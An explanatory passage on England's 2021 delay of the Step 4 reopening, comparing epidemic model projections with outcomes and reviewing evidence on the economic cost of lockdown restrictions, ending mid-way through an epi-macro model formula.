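All the models showed a large wave if Step 4 went ahead on 21 June. In Warwick's central projection, admissions peaked at 2,850 a day, with a 95% prediction interval of 1,530 to 4,800. LSHTM's *Modelling Step 4 of the UK Government's Spring 2021 "Roadmap"* projected 49,700 deaths by the end of October in one of its main scenarios, with a range of 35,600 to 67,200.

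These figures depended heavily on quantities that nobody yet knew. Warwick's central assumption was that two vaccine doses prevented 90–91% of hospital admissions with Delta. The peak was about three times as high with 86% protection as with 95%, because 14 in every 100 vaccinated people who would otherwise have needed hospital would still need it, compared with five at 95%. Assuming Delta was 20% more transmissible than in the central assumption gave a peak five times as high as assuming it was 20% less transmissible.

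SPI-M-O concluded that it could not determine with confidence whether opening on 21 June would put unsustainable pressure on the NHS, so the third test had no clear answer. The minutes of the *Ninety-second SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021) record the same conclusion. The advisers could not tell whether the wave would be considerably smaller or larger than the earlier ones.

The modellers were much more confident about the effect of waiting. Across the main scenarios, a four-week delay cut peak admissions by a third to a half, and longer delays brought little further benefit. Four weeks would give time to vaccinate many more people and would move the reopening close to the school holidays, when children mix less. SAGE stressed that a delay would prevent admissions and deaths rather than just postpone them. It would also allow time to collect better data on Delta and reduce the risk of having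 to reimpose restrictions. A two-week delay would help less, and splitting Step 4 into two stages might also help.

Models can project the difference between two policies more reliably than the outcome of either. If a modeller overestimates Delta's transmissibility, the projected peak is too high for reopening on either 21 June or 19 July, and much of the error cancels when the two are compared. But both projections also share assumptions about behaviour, which can affect how much the delay appears to achieve.

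### The decision to wait

On 14 June the prime minister, Boris Johnson, postponed Step 4 by up to four weeks. *Vaccination programme accelerated as Step 4 is paused* (Prime Minister's Office, 2021) announced that England had not met the four tests. Cases were at about 8,000 a day and growing by 64% a week, and hospital admissions were growing by 50% a week. The government would consider opening on 5 July if the data improved rapidly. The government also lifted the 30-guest limit on weddings from 21 June and shortened the gap between vaccine doses from 12 weeks to eight for people over 40.

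The same announcement contained evidence that the central projections were too pessimistic. New data suggested that two doses prevented up to 96% of hospital admissions with the Pfizer vaccine and 92% with AstraZeneca, while Warwick had assumed 91% and 90%. For Pfizer, the share of admissions that the vaccine failed to prevent was therefore as little as 4%, less than half the 9% Warwick had assumed.

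The new figures might have changed how big ministers expected the wave to be, but they were a weak reason to open on time. Warwick's optimistic scenario had assumed 95% protection and still showed a significant rise in admissions. A four-week delay reduced the peak by a similar proportion in that scenario too.

### What the July projections added

During the delay, Public Health England, the government's health agency, published estimates of vaccine protection against hospital admission with Delta. These estimates were close to June's optimistic assumptions. A survey also showed that adults were having about as many contacts as in late April to mid-May, even though the law now allowed many more.

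This second finding led Warwick to change how it modelled behaviour. *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2021) measures caution on a scale from 0% before the pandemic to 100% under a strict lockdown. The scale combines legal restrictions with voluntary caution, masks and isolation. In June the team had assumed that caution was around 50% after Step 3, but it now estimated from the data that it was closer to 75%. For Step 4 the team tried seven patterns, from a quick return to normal life to one that took about seven months, without assigning a probability to any of them.

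Five of the seven appear below, along with a worst case in which people immediately return to pre-pandemic behaviour. The figures are projected peaks in daily hospital admissions, with 95% prediction intervals.

| Behaviour after 19 July | Summer peak | Later peak |
|---|---|---|
| Small initial change, normal after about seven months | 668 (530–951) | 515, April 2022 |
| Small initial change, normal by 11 October | 713 (536–1,280) | 611, December 2021 |
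| Small initial change, normal by 9 August | 1,850 (813–3,850) | None |
| Large initial change, normal by 11 October | 1,680 (929–3,180) | None |
| Large initial change, normal by 30 August | 2,490 (1,270–4,760) | None |
| Normal at once (worst case) | 2,820 (1,430–5,370) | None |

A rough calculation, which ignores age and the lower infectiousness of vaccinated people, shows why behaviour made so much difference. Warwick estimated that a third of the population would still be susceptible to Delta on 19 July, so R would be about a third of its value in a population without immunity. In the scenario that reached normal behaviour by 11 October after a small initial change, that value started at 3.3, which gives an R of about 1.1 and a slowly growing wave. In the scenario with a peak of 2,490, it started at 6.3, which gives an R of about 2.1 and a much faster one.

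With more cautious assumptions about vaccines and an abrupt change in behaviour, the peak was 6,970 (interval 3,660 to 12,600). SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) of 7 July concluded that most scenarios peaked below January's level, but it could not rule out a wave of similar or larger size. It also concluded that deaths would almost certainly be considerably lower than in January.

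Admissions would probably double before any new measure affected them, so the committee advised ministers to activate contingency plans when admissions reached half the level the NHS could sustain. SPI-M-O did not know that level, but it noted that 1,000 admissions a day, with an average stay of nine days, would fill 9,000 beds.

### Going ahead on 19 July

Johnson confirmed the reopening on 12 July, with cases above 30,000 a day, up from 8,000 when England failed the tests in June. But each case was less likely to lead to a hospital admission than assumed in the June models. In *PM statement at coronavirus press conference*, Johnson (2021) said the delay had allowed 7 million more vaccinations. He asked people not to return to normal life at once and recommended masks in crowded indoor spaces.

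Officials were more worried in private. In an internal paper on Step 4, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they warned that admissions would probably "challenge, if not overwhelm, the NHS" and that hospitals would have to cancel some planned treatment. In another, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they listed disruption to schools, workplaces and public services among the risks of widespread infection. The first warning is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the third test, but "unsustainable pressure" had no numerical threshold, so ministers could still decide that England had passed.

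Cases then peaked at 56,282 on 15 July, four days before Step 4, and halved over the next two weeks, which none of the July scenarios had included. Sonabend and colleagues attribute the earlier surge mostly to the Euro 2020 football championship, which ended on 11 July. Infections had risen especially among young men, who had probably met more often to watch the matches. At the time, Imperial and other modelling groups mistook the surge for a late effect of Step 3.

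High case numbers also set off the "pingdemic", in which the NHS phone app sent a very large number of people alerts to isolate because they had been near an infected person. School holidays began soon afterwards. Because of these other changes, the fall in cases in the fortnight after Step 4 is not a reliable measure of the effect of ending restrictions.

### The projections against the outcome

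Keeling and colleagues later compared all six rounds of Warwick's projections with hospital data up to December 2021.

| Round | Main errors | Hospital admissions compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | No Delta; vaccine protection too low; vaccination too fast; people too quick to resume contacts | Within the wide intervals in the second half of 2021 |
| 29 March | No Delta; people too quick to resume contacts | Within the intervals until late August |
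| 4 May | No Delta; people too quick to resume contacts | Above the central projection, but mostly within the interval until September |
| 8 June | Central vaccine protection too low; people too quick to resume contacts | Below the central projection; within the interval until September under the optimistic vaccine assumptions |
| 6 July | No football surge or pingdemic | Mostly within the combined range of all scenarios |
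| 12 October | No further rise in Delta cases; no Omicron variant | Missed the October rise and the Omicron wave |

With a modest seasonal effect, the March projection's central line matched hospital admissions very well until the peak in late July, but only because two errors roughly cancelled. The team had left out Delta, which made the projection too low, and had assumed too many contacts, which made it too high. The errors did not cancel in May, when the model showed steady admissions while the real number began to climb.

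The most persistent error was overestimating how quickly people would resume contacts. In the first four rounds, Warwick assumed that people would use each new freedom as soon as they had it. This was a natural assumption because people had reduced their contacts very quickly when restrictions began, but they resumed them much more slowly. In June, concern about Delta even made people more cautious, when Warwick had assumed that Step 3 would make them less so.

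The June projections showed one broad peak followed by a decline, but hospital admissions stayed on a high plateau for about four months as people gradually resumed contacts and vaccine protection faded. The early rounds of projections also overestimated deaths, which the team thinks was probably because treatment had improved.

### The case against the models

This comparison is the Warwick team's lenient assessment of its own work. Keeling and colleagues judged whether the projections were close enough to inform policy. They chose not to make a rigorous statistical comparison because no projection can anticipate changes in behaviour or new variants. Unlike the forecast hubs, they did not score their models against a baseline or penalise wide intervals. They also compared only selected projections from each round. In June, the optimistic vaccine assumptions gave the closest match, but nobody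 could have confidently picked them out when ministers received the results.

The July intervals may have been too wide to be of much use. They ran from 530 admissions a day at the low end of the mildest scenario to 12,600 at the high end of the worst, and almost any outcome would have fallen within that range. A hospital manager could not use it to narrow down what to prepare for, and nobody could tell from it whether England met the third test.

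Another complaint, much discussed in the press, was that the modellers were too gloomy. The central June projections support this complaint, as does LSHTM's figure of 49,700 deaths by the end of October, which was higher than even the most pessimistic total in Imperial's later analysis (40,600 deaths by June 2022). The July projections assumed that people would not become more careful as infections rose, although they had done so throughout the pandemic, and this assumption tends to make large projected waves larger.

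But the errors ran in both directions. The May projection was too low, and the modellers did not warn of Delta in any of the first three rounds. A government that had learned to discount every projection as too pessimistic would have been poorly prepared in May. A more specific criticism is that the modellers were slow to stop assuming that a change in the law meant a change in behaviour. They could learn from their first three rounds, but they had little data on Step 3, and a new variant masked its effect.

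Keeling and colleagues reply that projections are scenarios rather than forecasts, and that a mismatch between a projection and what happened is useful because it exposes a wrong assumption. This is a good defence of modelling as research, but it is less help to ministers, who had to act on the central scenarios before anyone knew which assumptions were wrong.

### What the four weeks achieved

Every estimate of the delay's effect compares two runs of a model.

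| Estimate | Opening on 21 June | Opening later | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick, July 2021: peak daily admissions | 4,170 (2,430–7,360) | 2,540 (1,290–4,950) | 39% |
| Imperial, November 2021: peak daily admissions | 3,900 (1,500–5,700) | 1,400 (700–1,700) | 64% |
| LSHTM, June 2021: deaths by the end of October, with a five-week delay | 49,700 (35,600–67,200) | 43,500 (31,200–62,900) | 12% |

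Sonabend and colleagues also estimate that the delay reduced deaths up to June 2022 by about 20%. Their scenarios for opening on 21 June ranged from 13,400 to 40,600 deaths. If the 20% held across that range, the delay prevented roughly 2,700 to 8,100 deaths. The delay reduced the peak more than the total because it spread much of the wave over a longer period. The lower peak was still valuable because hospitals need enough capacity for the worst week.

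The Imperial estimate is the most favourable to the delay, and its researchers were not neutral, since their group had advised the government. Marc Baguelin, one of the team, said in Imperial College London's *England's COVID-19 roadmap successful in balancing transmission and immunity* that the models gave "a strong signal that a month delay was needed". But Imperial used data from after the reopening and assumed that contacts rose gradually, as they did. The benefit would have been larger if people had rushed back to normal life. *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants*, which used a different kind of model, also found that a month's delay would substantially dampen the wave but not prevent growth.

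According to Imperial, opening on 21 June would not have caused a substantial wave if Delta had never arrived. The original timetable was therefore reasonable for the virus the government knew about in February. The plan's fourth test, on new variants, allowed ministers to depart from that timetable.

None of these estimates includes the harm caused by four more weeks of restrictions. Most businesses were already open, so the delay did less harm than a month of full lockdown would have, but it hit nightclubs, events and other businesses that were still closed or limited heavily. Rosanna Barnard, who led LSHTM's analysis, called the delay sensible epidemiologically and acknowledged the harm to livelihoods, especially in hospitality.

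### A summer wave or a winter one

Johnson argued against delaying reopening by more than four weeks. He said that opening in September or later would be worse because the weather would be colder and schools would be back, while July had the "natural firebreak" of the school holidays.

Warwick's scenarios partly support this argument. When people returned to normal slowly, fewer caught the virus in summer, so fewer were immune when winter made transmission easier. In the scenario where behaviour changed little at first and reached normal by 11 October, admissions peaked at 713 a day in summer and again at 611 a day in December. The scenarios with the fastest returns to normal had much higher summer peaks and no winter peak.

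However, neither the Imperial nor the LSHTM central results showed a significant separate winter wave, and all the winter waves in the July projections were much smaller than the previous year's. The argument also depends on how people become immune. Summer is a better time than winter to catch the virus if people will catch it eventually, but waiting prevents infections if a vaccine can protect them first. Warwick expected every adult who wanted two doses to have had them by 24 September, with full protection two to three weeks later. It left out booster doses, which would make a winter wave smaller, and fading immunity, which would make it larger. LSHTM's June modelling suggested that waiting until all adults had received both doses would largely remove the summer wave, unless Delta proved especially transmissible or good at evading immunity.

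Seasonality is a fair but not decisive argument against delaying the reopening until September. It is not an argument against the four-week delay, which moved the reopening into the school holidays. We can't tell from the actual winter whether the argument was right, because Omicron arrived in December and spread even among people whom vaccines or earlier infections had protected against Delta.

### Good decisions and good results

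The public inquiry approves of the delay. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces its finding that all four UK governments "sensibly heeded the scientific advice". A fair judgement has to rest on what ministers could know on the day rather than on how the decision turned out.

On 14 June the government knew that hospital admissions were growing by half every week and that its advisers could not rule out a wave larger than January's. It also knew that a four-week delay would allow millions of vaccinations and provide better evidence on how well the vaccines worked against Delta. That evidence was reassuring, and admissions stayed below the central projections. This does not make the delay a mistake, because opening on time could have forced the government to close again if the vaccines had proved weaker.

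The decision of 12 July is harder to assess. Admissions did not overwhelm the NHS, but much of the fall in cases that began on 15 July was due to the end of a football tournament and to an app that told people to stay at home. Ministers could not have counted on either. On the evidence they had, a wave as large as January's was still possible, and the government had not said publicly at what level of admissions it would reimpose restrictions.

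The government would also have learned less by delaying again in July than it did by delaying in June. In June, the main unknown was how well the vaccines worked, which researchers could measure while restrictions stayed in place. By July, the main unknown was how quickly people would return to their old lives once restrictions ended, which the government could learn only by lifting them. This made a prepared response more important than another month of data. SPI-M-O advised acting at half the critical level, but that advice was of little use until someone set the critical level.

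## What another week of lockdown costs the economy

The economic cost of a delay such as England's in 2021 is much smaller than the total economic loss from the pandemic, and harder to measure.

UK gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, fell by 9.3% in 2020. In *Covid and the UK Economy*, a speech she gave as chief economic adviser at the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, Lombardelli explains that this figure combines the effects of the virus, the restrictions and the government's support for firms and workers. The next decision about lockdown may affect only a small part of such a loss. Suppose people in a small country normally spend £100 million a week. Under lockdown they spend £75 million, but without it they would spend only £80 million, because many of them are afraid of the virus. Another week of lockdown would then account for £5 million of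 the £25 million drop in spending.

| Loss | Comparison | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | A normal week against a week under lockdown | £25 million |
| Loss caused by the order | A week without the order against a week under lockdown | £5 million |
| Cost of one more week | Reopening now against reopening a week later | Depends on how spending recovers |

People return to the shops gradually after a lockdown. Suppose that weekly spending rises by £1 million in each of the five weeks after reopening and then stays at £80 million. If the government reopens a week later, spending is £1 million lower in each of those five weeks, so the delay costs £5 million. An estimate based only on the first week would put the cost at £1 million, which is far too low.

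The real cost may be lower than this because people make some of their postponed purchases later, or higher if the extra week causes firms to fail. It also depends on how people and firms behave that week, which may differ from how they behaved when the lockdown began.

Lombardelli says the Treasury could not meaningfully model the overall cost of lockdown because nobody knew how the virus or people's behaviour would have developed without one. *Economic policy during Covid-19* (Joyce, 2025), an expert report for the UK's public inquiry, treats the virus and the restrictions as a combined shock for much the same reason. Researchers made more progress by comparing places that had similar epidemics but different rules.

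### Two sides of a border

Governments locked down when infections were rising, and rising infections also kept people at home. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) show in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* that simply comparing weeks with and without a stay-at-home order is therefore misleading. They used mobile phone locations to count customer visits to 2.25 million US businesses between March and mid-May 2020. Visits fell by about 60% from the start of March to the middle of April, and the orders appeared to cut visits by about half in the simple comparison.

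The economists then compared only businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work. Some zones include places with different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa did not. People on both sides faced a similar risk and heard similar news, so a difference in visits is probably due to the order. In this comparison, the orders cut visits by only about 7%.

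The result was almost the same whether one side of the border never locked down or locked down later. Customers did not travel further to shop after an order, so there was no sign that they were crossing the border to avoid it. Visits fell more in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and more at busy shops than at quiet ones in the same industry, as one would expect if people feared infection. Activity fell by 8% when governments imposed orders and rose by 5% when they repealed them.

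These data count visits rather than spending, so they would show a loss where there is none if people shopped half as often and spent twice as much each time. A small overall effect can also hide large losses for particular businesses, because the orders moved customers from restaurants and bars to grocers and from "nonessential" shops to "essential" ones.

### Denmark and Sweden

Comparing whole countries avoids relying on border towns. *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (Andersen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) compares Denmark with Sweden using the accounts of about 860,000 Danske Bank customers, 760,000 of them in Denmark. The two countries had similar epidemics until early March 2020. Denmark then closed schools, shopping malls, hairdressers and cinemas and limited restaurants to takeaway, while Sweden relied mostly on advice.

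The researchers compared each day's spending with the same weekday a year earlier, then measured how much this year-on-year change fell between early 2020 and the period from 11 March to 5 April. In Denmark, spending went from 2.9% above the previous year to 25.9% below it, a fall of 28.7 percentage points (the figures are rounded). In Sweden, the fall was 24.8 points. From the difference, they estimate that the Danish shutdown reduced consumer spending by 3.9 points, about a seventh of Denmark's total fall.

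Young adults bore most of this cost. Spending by people aged 18 to 29 fell about 10 points more in Denmark than in Sweden, but spending by people over 70 fell about 5 points less. Andersen and colleagues think older Danes felt safer in shops and on public transport because the shutdown had reduced infections. The 3.9 points are therefore what remains after subtracting the extra spending by people the shutdown protected.

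Other differences between the countries could distort the comparison, but the researchers found that stock markets moved almost identically and government support was very similar. Unemployment claims rose slightly faster in Denmark. Sweden did have some restrictions, including a ban on large gatherings and table-only service in bars and restaurants, so the estimate is the cost of going from light restrictions to strict ones. The estimate covers less than four weeks. Over a full year, *Coronavirus pandemic in the Nordic countries* finds that output and unemployment recovered on a similar timeline in Sweden and its neighbours, which suggests that Sweden's early advantage did not last.

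### What reopening restored

The cost of another week depends on what people would do if the order ended, which may not be the reverse of what they did when it began. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2020), in *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19*, compared US states that reopened in spring 2020 with similar states that had not yet reopened. In the two weeks after reopening, card spending rose 1.15 percentage points more in the states that reopened. Spending and employment had fallen well before the states locked down.

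Richer households cut their spending the most. By mid-April, people in the quarter of postcodes with the highest incomes were spending 35% less than in January, and those in the poorest quarter 21% less. The cuts were concentrated in services such as hotels and restaurants, where customers meet staff in person. Chetty and colleagues conclude that these households spent less to avoid infection, rather than because they were short of money.

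Gupta et al. (2020) found a similar pattern in phone data. Americans began moving around less before their states issued stay-at-home orders, and people in states that never issued one also moved less. In spring, most of the increase in movement came before the official reopenings, and policy explained almost none of it.

### Fear that crosses the border

All of these comparisons cancel out any effect an order has on both sides. If the Illinois order frightened people in Iowa, visits fell in both states, and the border method counts that shared fall as voluntary caution. The Danish shutdown may have alarmed Swedes in the same way. People who stayed home before their own state acted may also have been responding to news of lockdowns elsewhere.

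Border areas may also be unusual, because a town whose residents work and shop across a state line might respond less to its own state's rules. The Scandinavian comparison helps with this problem, since the Swedish customers lived all over the country and made less than 1% of their card purchases in Denmark. It doesn't remove the first problem, which is that lifting a national lockdown changes the rules everywhere and may also persuade people that going out is safe. The border estimate could therefore be too low for a national decision, and nobody can observe by how much.

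### Larger estimates

Dantas and Robbins (2021) find a much larger effect in *Covid-19 Businesses Reopenings and Consumer Spending* than Chetty and colleagues do, partly because they measure something narrower. They estimate that allowing shops to reopen raised total US retail spending by 9.5% of its level a year earlier, and that allowing restaurants to reopen raised restaurant spending by 8.6%.

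The two studies also date the reopenings differently. Chetty and colleagues used the day a state began to reopen, which was 27 April for Minnesota. But shops there did not open until 18 May, and restaurants could not serve customers indoors until 10 June, so a comparison that ends two weeks after 27 April misses both changes. Dantas and Robbins used the dates when shops and restaurants could open, and followed spending until the end of 2020. Spending peaked about a month after shops reopened.

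Most of the direct effect came from nonessential spending in shops, which rose by 68.4 points. This is plausible because such spending is close to zero while the shops are shut. But it normally makes up only 8% of retail spending, so it accounts for about 5.5 of the 9.5 points. The other 4 would have to come from essential and online shopping, where the estimated effects were small and could have been due to chance. On the other hand, the data cover only large firms, and small shops probably lose more in a lockdown because fewer of them sell online.

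Fear of the virus and lockdown orders also reduced spending at different times. Equitable Growth's *COVID-19 lockdown policy in the United States* compares Illinois and Massachusetts, which closed shops, with Nebraska and Arkansas, which didn't. At first, nonessential spending in shops fell almost to zero in all four states. After a few weeks it rose sharply in Nebraska and Arkansas but stayed low in Illinois. A study that ends in early April mostly covers the period when people would have stayed at home anyway. The order holds back spending more later, when the government is deciding whether to extend it.

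Job losses also point to a larger role for the orders. *Unemployment Effects of Stay-at-Home Orders* (Baek, McCrory and colleagues, 2020) used the different dates of US states' orders to estimate their effect on new claims for unemployment benefit. Each week under an order added claims equal to 1.9% of a state's jobs, relative to other states. In a state with a million jobs, that is 19,000 more claims a week. The researchers attribute about 4 million of the 17 million claims between 14 March and 4 April, or nearly a quarter, to the orders.

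Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2020) conclude in *The Cost of the Covid-19 Crisis* that lockdowns can account for much of the fall in employment, as well as falls in spending. They compared survey answers from more than 10,000 people in places that locked down at different times. Goolsbee and Syverson object that the survey relied on people's own reports of whether they were under lockdown. Someone who stayed at home out of fear might wrongly report being under lockdown, which would make lockdowns look more harmful than they were.

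If each estimate still held at the time of a decision, one more week would cost roughly the following:

| Study | Data from | Loss from one more week |
|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson | March to mid-May 2020 | 5% of the week's customer visits |
| Andersen and colleagues | 11 March to 5 April 2020 | 3.9% of a normal week's consumer spending |
| Chetty and colleagues | Two weeks before and after reopening | At least 1.15% of a normal week's card spending |
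| Dantas and Robbins | Up to the end of 2020 | 9.5% of a normal week's retail spending |
| Baek and colleagues | 14 March to 4 April 2020 | New unemployment claims equal to 1.9% of jobs |

The figures measure different things, so averaging them would mean little. In the better-controlled comparisons, the orders consistently caused a minor part of the collapse in total consumer spending in spring 2020. Dantas and Robbins followed spending long enough to see it recover, so their figures for shops and restaurants are a better guide for a decision made a month or more into a lockdown.

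The gain from reopening can also fade. The Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that visits to nonessential businesses rose strongly after states reopened. But in the states that had reopened early, people's movements fell by 10% from mid-June 2020, when cases surged.

An order can achieve a lot even if its economic cost is small. Syverson's business school, Chicago Booth, reports his argument that people take precautions only while the benefit to themselves exceeds the inconvenience. They don't fully count the harm of infecting others, so there is a case for restricting contact more than they would choose to themselves.

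### How the cost changes over time

The first lockdown is a poor guide to the cost of later ones. Vanessa MacDougall, who ran the Treasury's economics group at the time, reports in *Witness Statement of Vanessa MacDougall* (2025) that UK output fell by over 20% in the second quarter of 2020 and then grew by nearly 17% over the summer as restrictions ended. A 20% fall followed by a 17% rise leaves output more than 6% below where it started. Both figures reflect voluntary caution as well as the lockdown orders, since people became more cautious in the spring and less so in the summer.

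In March 2020 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, told the Treasury that output would fall by an estimated 35% that quarter. Output fell less than that, even though the lockdown restrictions lasted longer than the forecaster had assumed.

Firms also learned to trade under restrictions. Lombardelli reports these shares of firms that had stopped trading:

| | First lockdown, spring 2020 | Second lockdown, November 2020 |
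|---|---|---|
| All firms | 24% | 11% |
| Hotels, restaurants and other food and accommodation firms | 82% | 55% |

Adaptation does not explain the whole improvement, because the rules also differed. England kept its schools open in November, for example. But adaptation clearly mattered. James Benford, who took over from MacDougall in November 2020, recalls in *Witness Statement of James Benford* (2025) that some restaurants and pubs set up outdoor areas. An early estimate of a restriction's cost was therefore not necessarily valid when the government used the restriction again.

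Adaptation lowers the cost of an extra week, but fading fear raises it because more people would go out if the government let them. The cost can also rise during a long lockdown as firms run out of money. Joyce describes how a recession can cause lasting damage, which economists call scarring. When a sound firm closes, its working practices and shared knowledge are lost. Workers who lose a job that suited them may take years to find another as good, and their skills can decline in the meantime.

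Such damage can last for more than a year. Chetty and colleagues found that in December 2021 the number of low-wage jobs in the US was still 13.5% below its earlier level, although consumer spending had fully recovered. They trace this to the collapse in spending at the start of the pandemic, most of which they attribute to fear, so lockdowns can't be blamed for all of the loss. Still, a government can't assume that every loss ends when shops reopen.

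Britain tried to prevent scarring with its furlough scheme, which paid the wages of staff who had no work to do. The scheme supported nearly 12 million jobs at a cost of £70 billion. UK unemployment peaked at 5.2%, whereas Lombardelli would have expected 9–12% from the fall in output. Adding the furlough bill to lost output would count much of the same loss twice, because the scheme replaced income that workers would otherwise have earned by producing that output.

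### Measuring the economy before the official figures arrive

Official UK GDP figures came out too late to show the economic effect of one change in restrictions before ministers decided on the next. The first estimate for each month appears about 45 days after the month ends. At the first review of the English lockdown, due by 16 April 2020, the latest available figures were therefore for February, before the lockdown began. When ministers postponed Step 4 on 14 June 2021, the latest figures were for April at best, before indoor restaurants had reopened.

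The Treasury filled the gap with faster data. Google published daily figures on how much time people spent in shops, at work and on public transport, and the booking service OpenTable published restaurant reservations. Revolut, a financial technology company, privately shared anonymous data on its customers' spending. The Office for National Statistics began a rapid survey of businesses, and tax records gave early estimates of employment.

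Treasury economists combined sources like these in a nowcast, an estimate of GDP for the current month. One of their two models estimated the output of each industry and added up the results. The other estimated total GDP directly from the faster indicators. Both relied on past relationships between the indicators and output, which the pandemic disrupted, so the economists had to keep revising the method.

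Mobility data can overstate how much output is lost in a lockdown. An accountant who works from home may produce as much as before, but her missing commute looks like lost activity. As more people learn to work from home, the same drop in mobility means a smaller drop in output.

Card data measure spending more directly, but their coverage is uneven. Dantas and Robbins used data from a firm that tracked richer households than average and left out small businesses and cash. Year-on-year changes in the firm's retail figures had a correlation of only 0.38 with the official ones (1 is a perfect match). The correlation rose to 0.80 after the researchers corrected the weight of each industry and of online shopping. Andersen and colleagues also counted cash withdrawals, because cash use fell sharply and card data alone would have missed that part of the decline.

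With such corrections, researchers can measure the effect of a policy within weeks. Chetty and colleagues usually published their figures within a week of the transactions. The US government began sending stimulus payments on 4 January 2021, and by 26 January the team had published an estimate of how much of the money people were spending. A government could use the same method after each step of reopening if some regions reopened before others. When a whole country reopens on one day, as England did at each step in 2021, researchers have no group left for comparison.

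### Which restriction to lift first

A government that lifts restrictions one at a time can start with those that cost the most relative to the transmission they prevent. Benford calls a ranking of restrictions on this basis the most useful evidence the Treasury had. Compulsory masks did well, while closing shops was a more expensive way to control the virus. The ranking helped the UK government decide the order in which to lift restrictions, and which to reimpose if it had to.

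The following example uses invented numbers:

| Restriction | Reduction in R | Cost a week | Cost a week per 0.1 reduction in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks in shops | 0.05 | £5 million | £10 million |
| Working from home | 0.20 | £100 million | £50 million |
| Closing restaurants | 0.10 | £150 million | £150 million |
| Closing nonessential shops | 0.05 | £125 million | £250 million |

Suppose that R is 0.75 and the government is willing to let it rise to 0.95. Sending everyone back to the office would add £100 million a week to the economy and raise R to 0.95. Reopening shops and restaurants instead would add £275 million a week and raise R only to 0.90.

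The Treasury estimated the cost of real restrictions using data from autumn 2020, when different parts of England had different rules. Its economists first estimated how GDP moved with Google's mobility data. They then compared mobility between areas under stricter and looser rules, and converted the difference into output. This was much faster than waiting for regional GDP figures. But the government had imposed stricter rules where infections were higher, so fear may have caused some of the difference in mobility. The Treasury's economists also used epi-macro models, which link the spread of infection to work and spending, but Lombardelli found these too sensitive to their assumptions to be much practical use.

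The ranking depends on which other restrictions are in force. Closing restaurants prevents fewer infections if people meet at home instead, and it costs less if most customers are already staying away. A restriction can also become cheaper as firms adapt, so the government has to keep updating the ranking.

In *Voluntary or mandatory restrictions?*, Andersson finds from European data for 2020 that the economic cost rises rapidly as governments add restrictions, while each added restriction has little further effect on excess deaths. If that is right, lifting the first few restrictions brings most of the economic gain from reopening. The finding on deaths is less certain, because countries with worse epidemics tended to impose more restrictions, which makes restrictions look less effective than they are.

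### Losses that output figures miss

A ranking based on output alone would undervalue schools. Closing schools reduces output immediately only insofar as parents miss work, and any harm to pupils' earnings appears years later. Chetty and colleagues measured part of the immediate loss of learning with data from Zearn, an online mathematics platform that nearly a million American primary school children used in their lessons. When schools moved to remote teaching in spring 2020, children in richer areas did less on the platform at first but soon returned to normal. Children in poorer areas completed 50% fewer lessons until the end of the school year.

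Those children lost about half a week's lessons on the platform for each week of remote teaching. Completed lessons are only a rough measure of learning, and these data come from a single mathematics platform. The comparison is still useful for a reopening decision because it shows that an average across all children would understate the harm to the poorest.

GDP also doesn't show who loses income. Lombardelli cites research by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, which found that low earners in the UK were seven times as likely as high earners to work in a sector the government had closed. People under 25 were about two and a half times as likely to do so as older workers, and women about a third more likely than men. Young and low-paid workers also tended to have few savings, according to Joyce. If a week of lockdown costs the country 4% of its output, these workers are much worse off when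 a few people lose their whole wage than when everyone loses 4%.

Poorer mental health is harder to measure by the week. Isolation under lockdown can cause it, but so can bereavement, fear of infection and job loss, and some of these would continue or get worse if the government reopened too early. Like the total fall in GDP, estimates of the total deterioration during the pandemic don't separate the effect of the lockdown order from the effect of the virus. Joyce also points to evidence that recessions damage health in the short and long term, so a study of isolation alone would miss the part of the harm that comes from lost work.

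Consumer spending figures can miss a loss completely. If people spend on groceries what they used to spend in restaurants, total spending stays the same, although they would rather have eaten out with friends. Someone who isn't allowed to visit an elderly parent loses something that has no price. Even if a government can't put a reliable figure on these losses, listing them beside the lost output when it decides on another week is better than counting them as zero.

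## Whether epidemic control and economic activity conflict

A lockdown reduces output, but so does an epidemic that frightens customers and workers into staying at home. The cost of one more week of restrictions therefore doesn't show whether a country would be richer without them. Economists try to answer that by comparing whole strategies over a year or more, using models in which the epidemic and the economy affect each other.

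### The trade-off frontier

Suppose a government could follow any of four strategies until a vaccine arrives. The numbers are invented.

| Strategy | Deaths | Lost income |
|---|---|---|
| Light restrictions | 40,000 | £10 billion |
| Late lockdown | 30,000 | £30 billion |
| Early lockdown | 20,000 | £20 billion |
| Near-elimination | 5,000 | £45 billion |

The late lockdown is a bad choice however the government weighs deaths against income, because the early one leads to fewer deaths and costs less. The other three strategies lie on the trade-off frontier, which gives the least economic loss attainable for each number of deaths. Along the frontier, a government can prevent more deaths only by giving up income, so it has to decide how much income each death avoided is worth. Better measures can shift the frontier itself, as would happen if mass testing cut the early lockdown's deaths to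 15,000 and its cost to £12 billion.

People who see no conflict between epidemic control and the economy in effect dispute the first row. If the economy lost £25 billion under light restrictions because frightened customers stayed away, the early lockdown would be better than light restrictions for both health and income. Near-elimination would still cost more than the early lockdown.

*The Great Lockdown and the Big Stimulus* (Kaplan, Moll and Violante, 2020) traced a frontier of this kind for the United States and found large economic costs under every combination of health and economic policy it considered. The people most exposed to the economic damage also tended to be financially vulnerable, so governments were choosing both the size of the losses and who would bear them.

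### How an epi-macro model works

Economists use epi-macro models to calculate points on the frontier. Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt (2020), in *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics*, built an early one for COVID-19, which advances a week at a time. Susceptible people catch the virus from infected people while shopping, at work or elsewhere, and the number of new infections in a week is

T = π₁(S × Cₛ)(I × Cᵢ) + π₂(S × Nₛ)(I × Nᵢ) + π₃ × S × I

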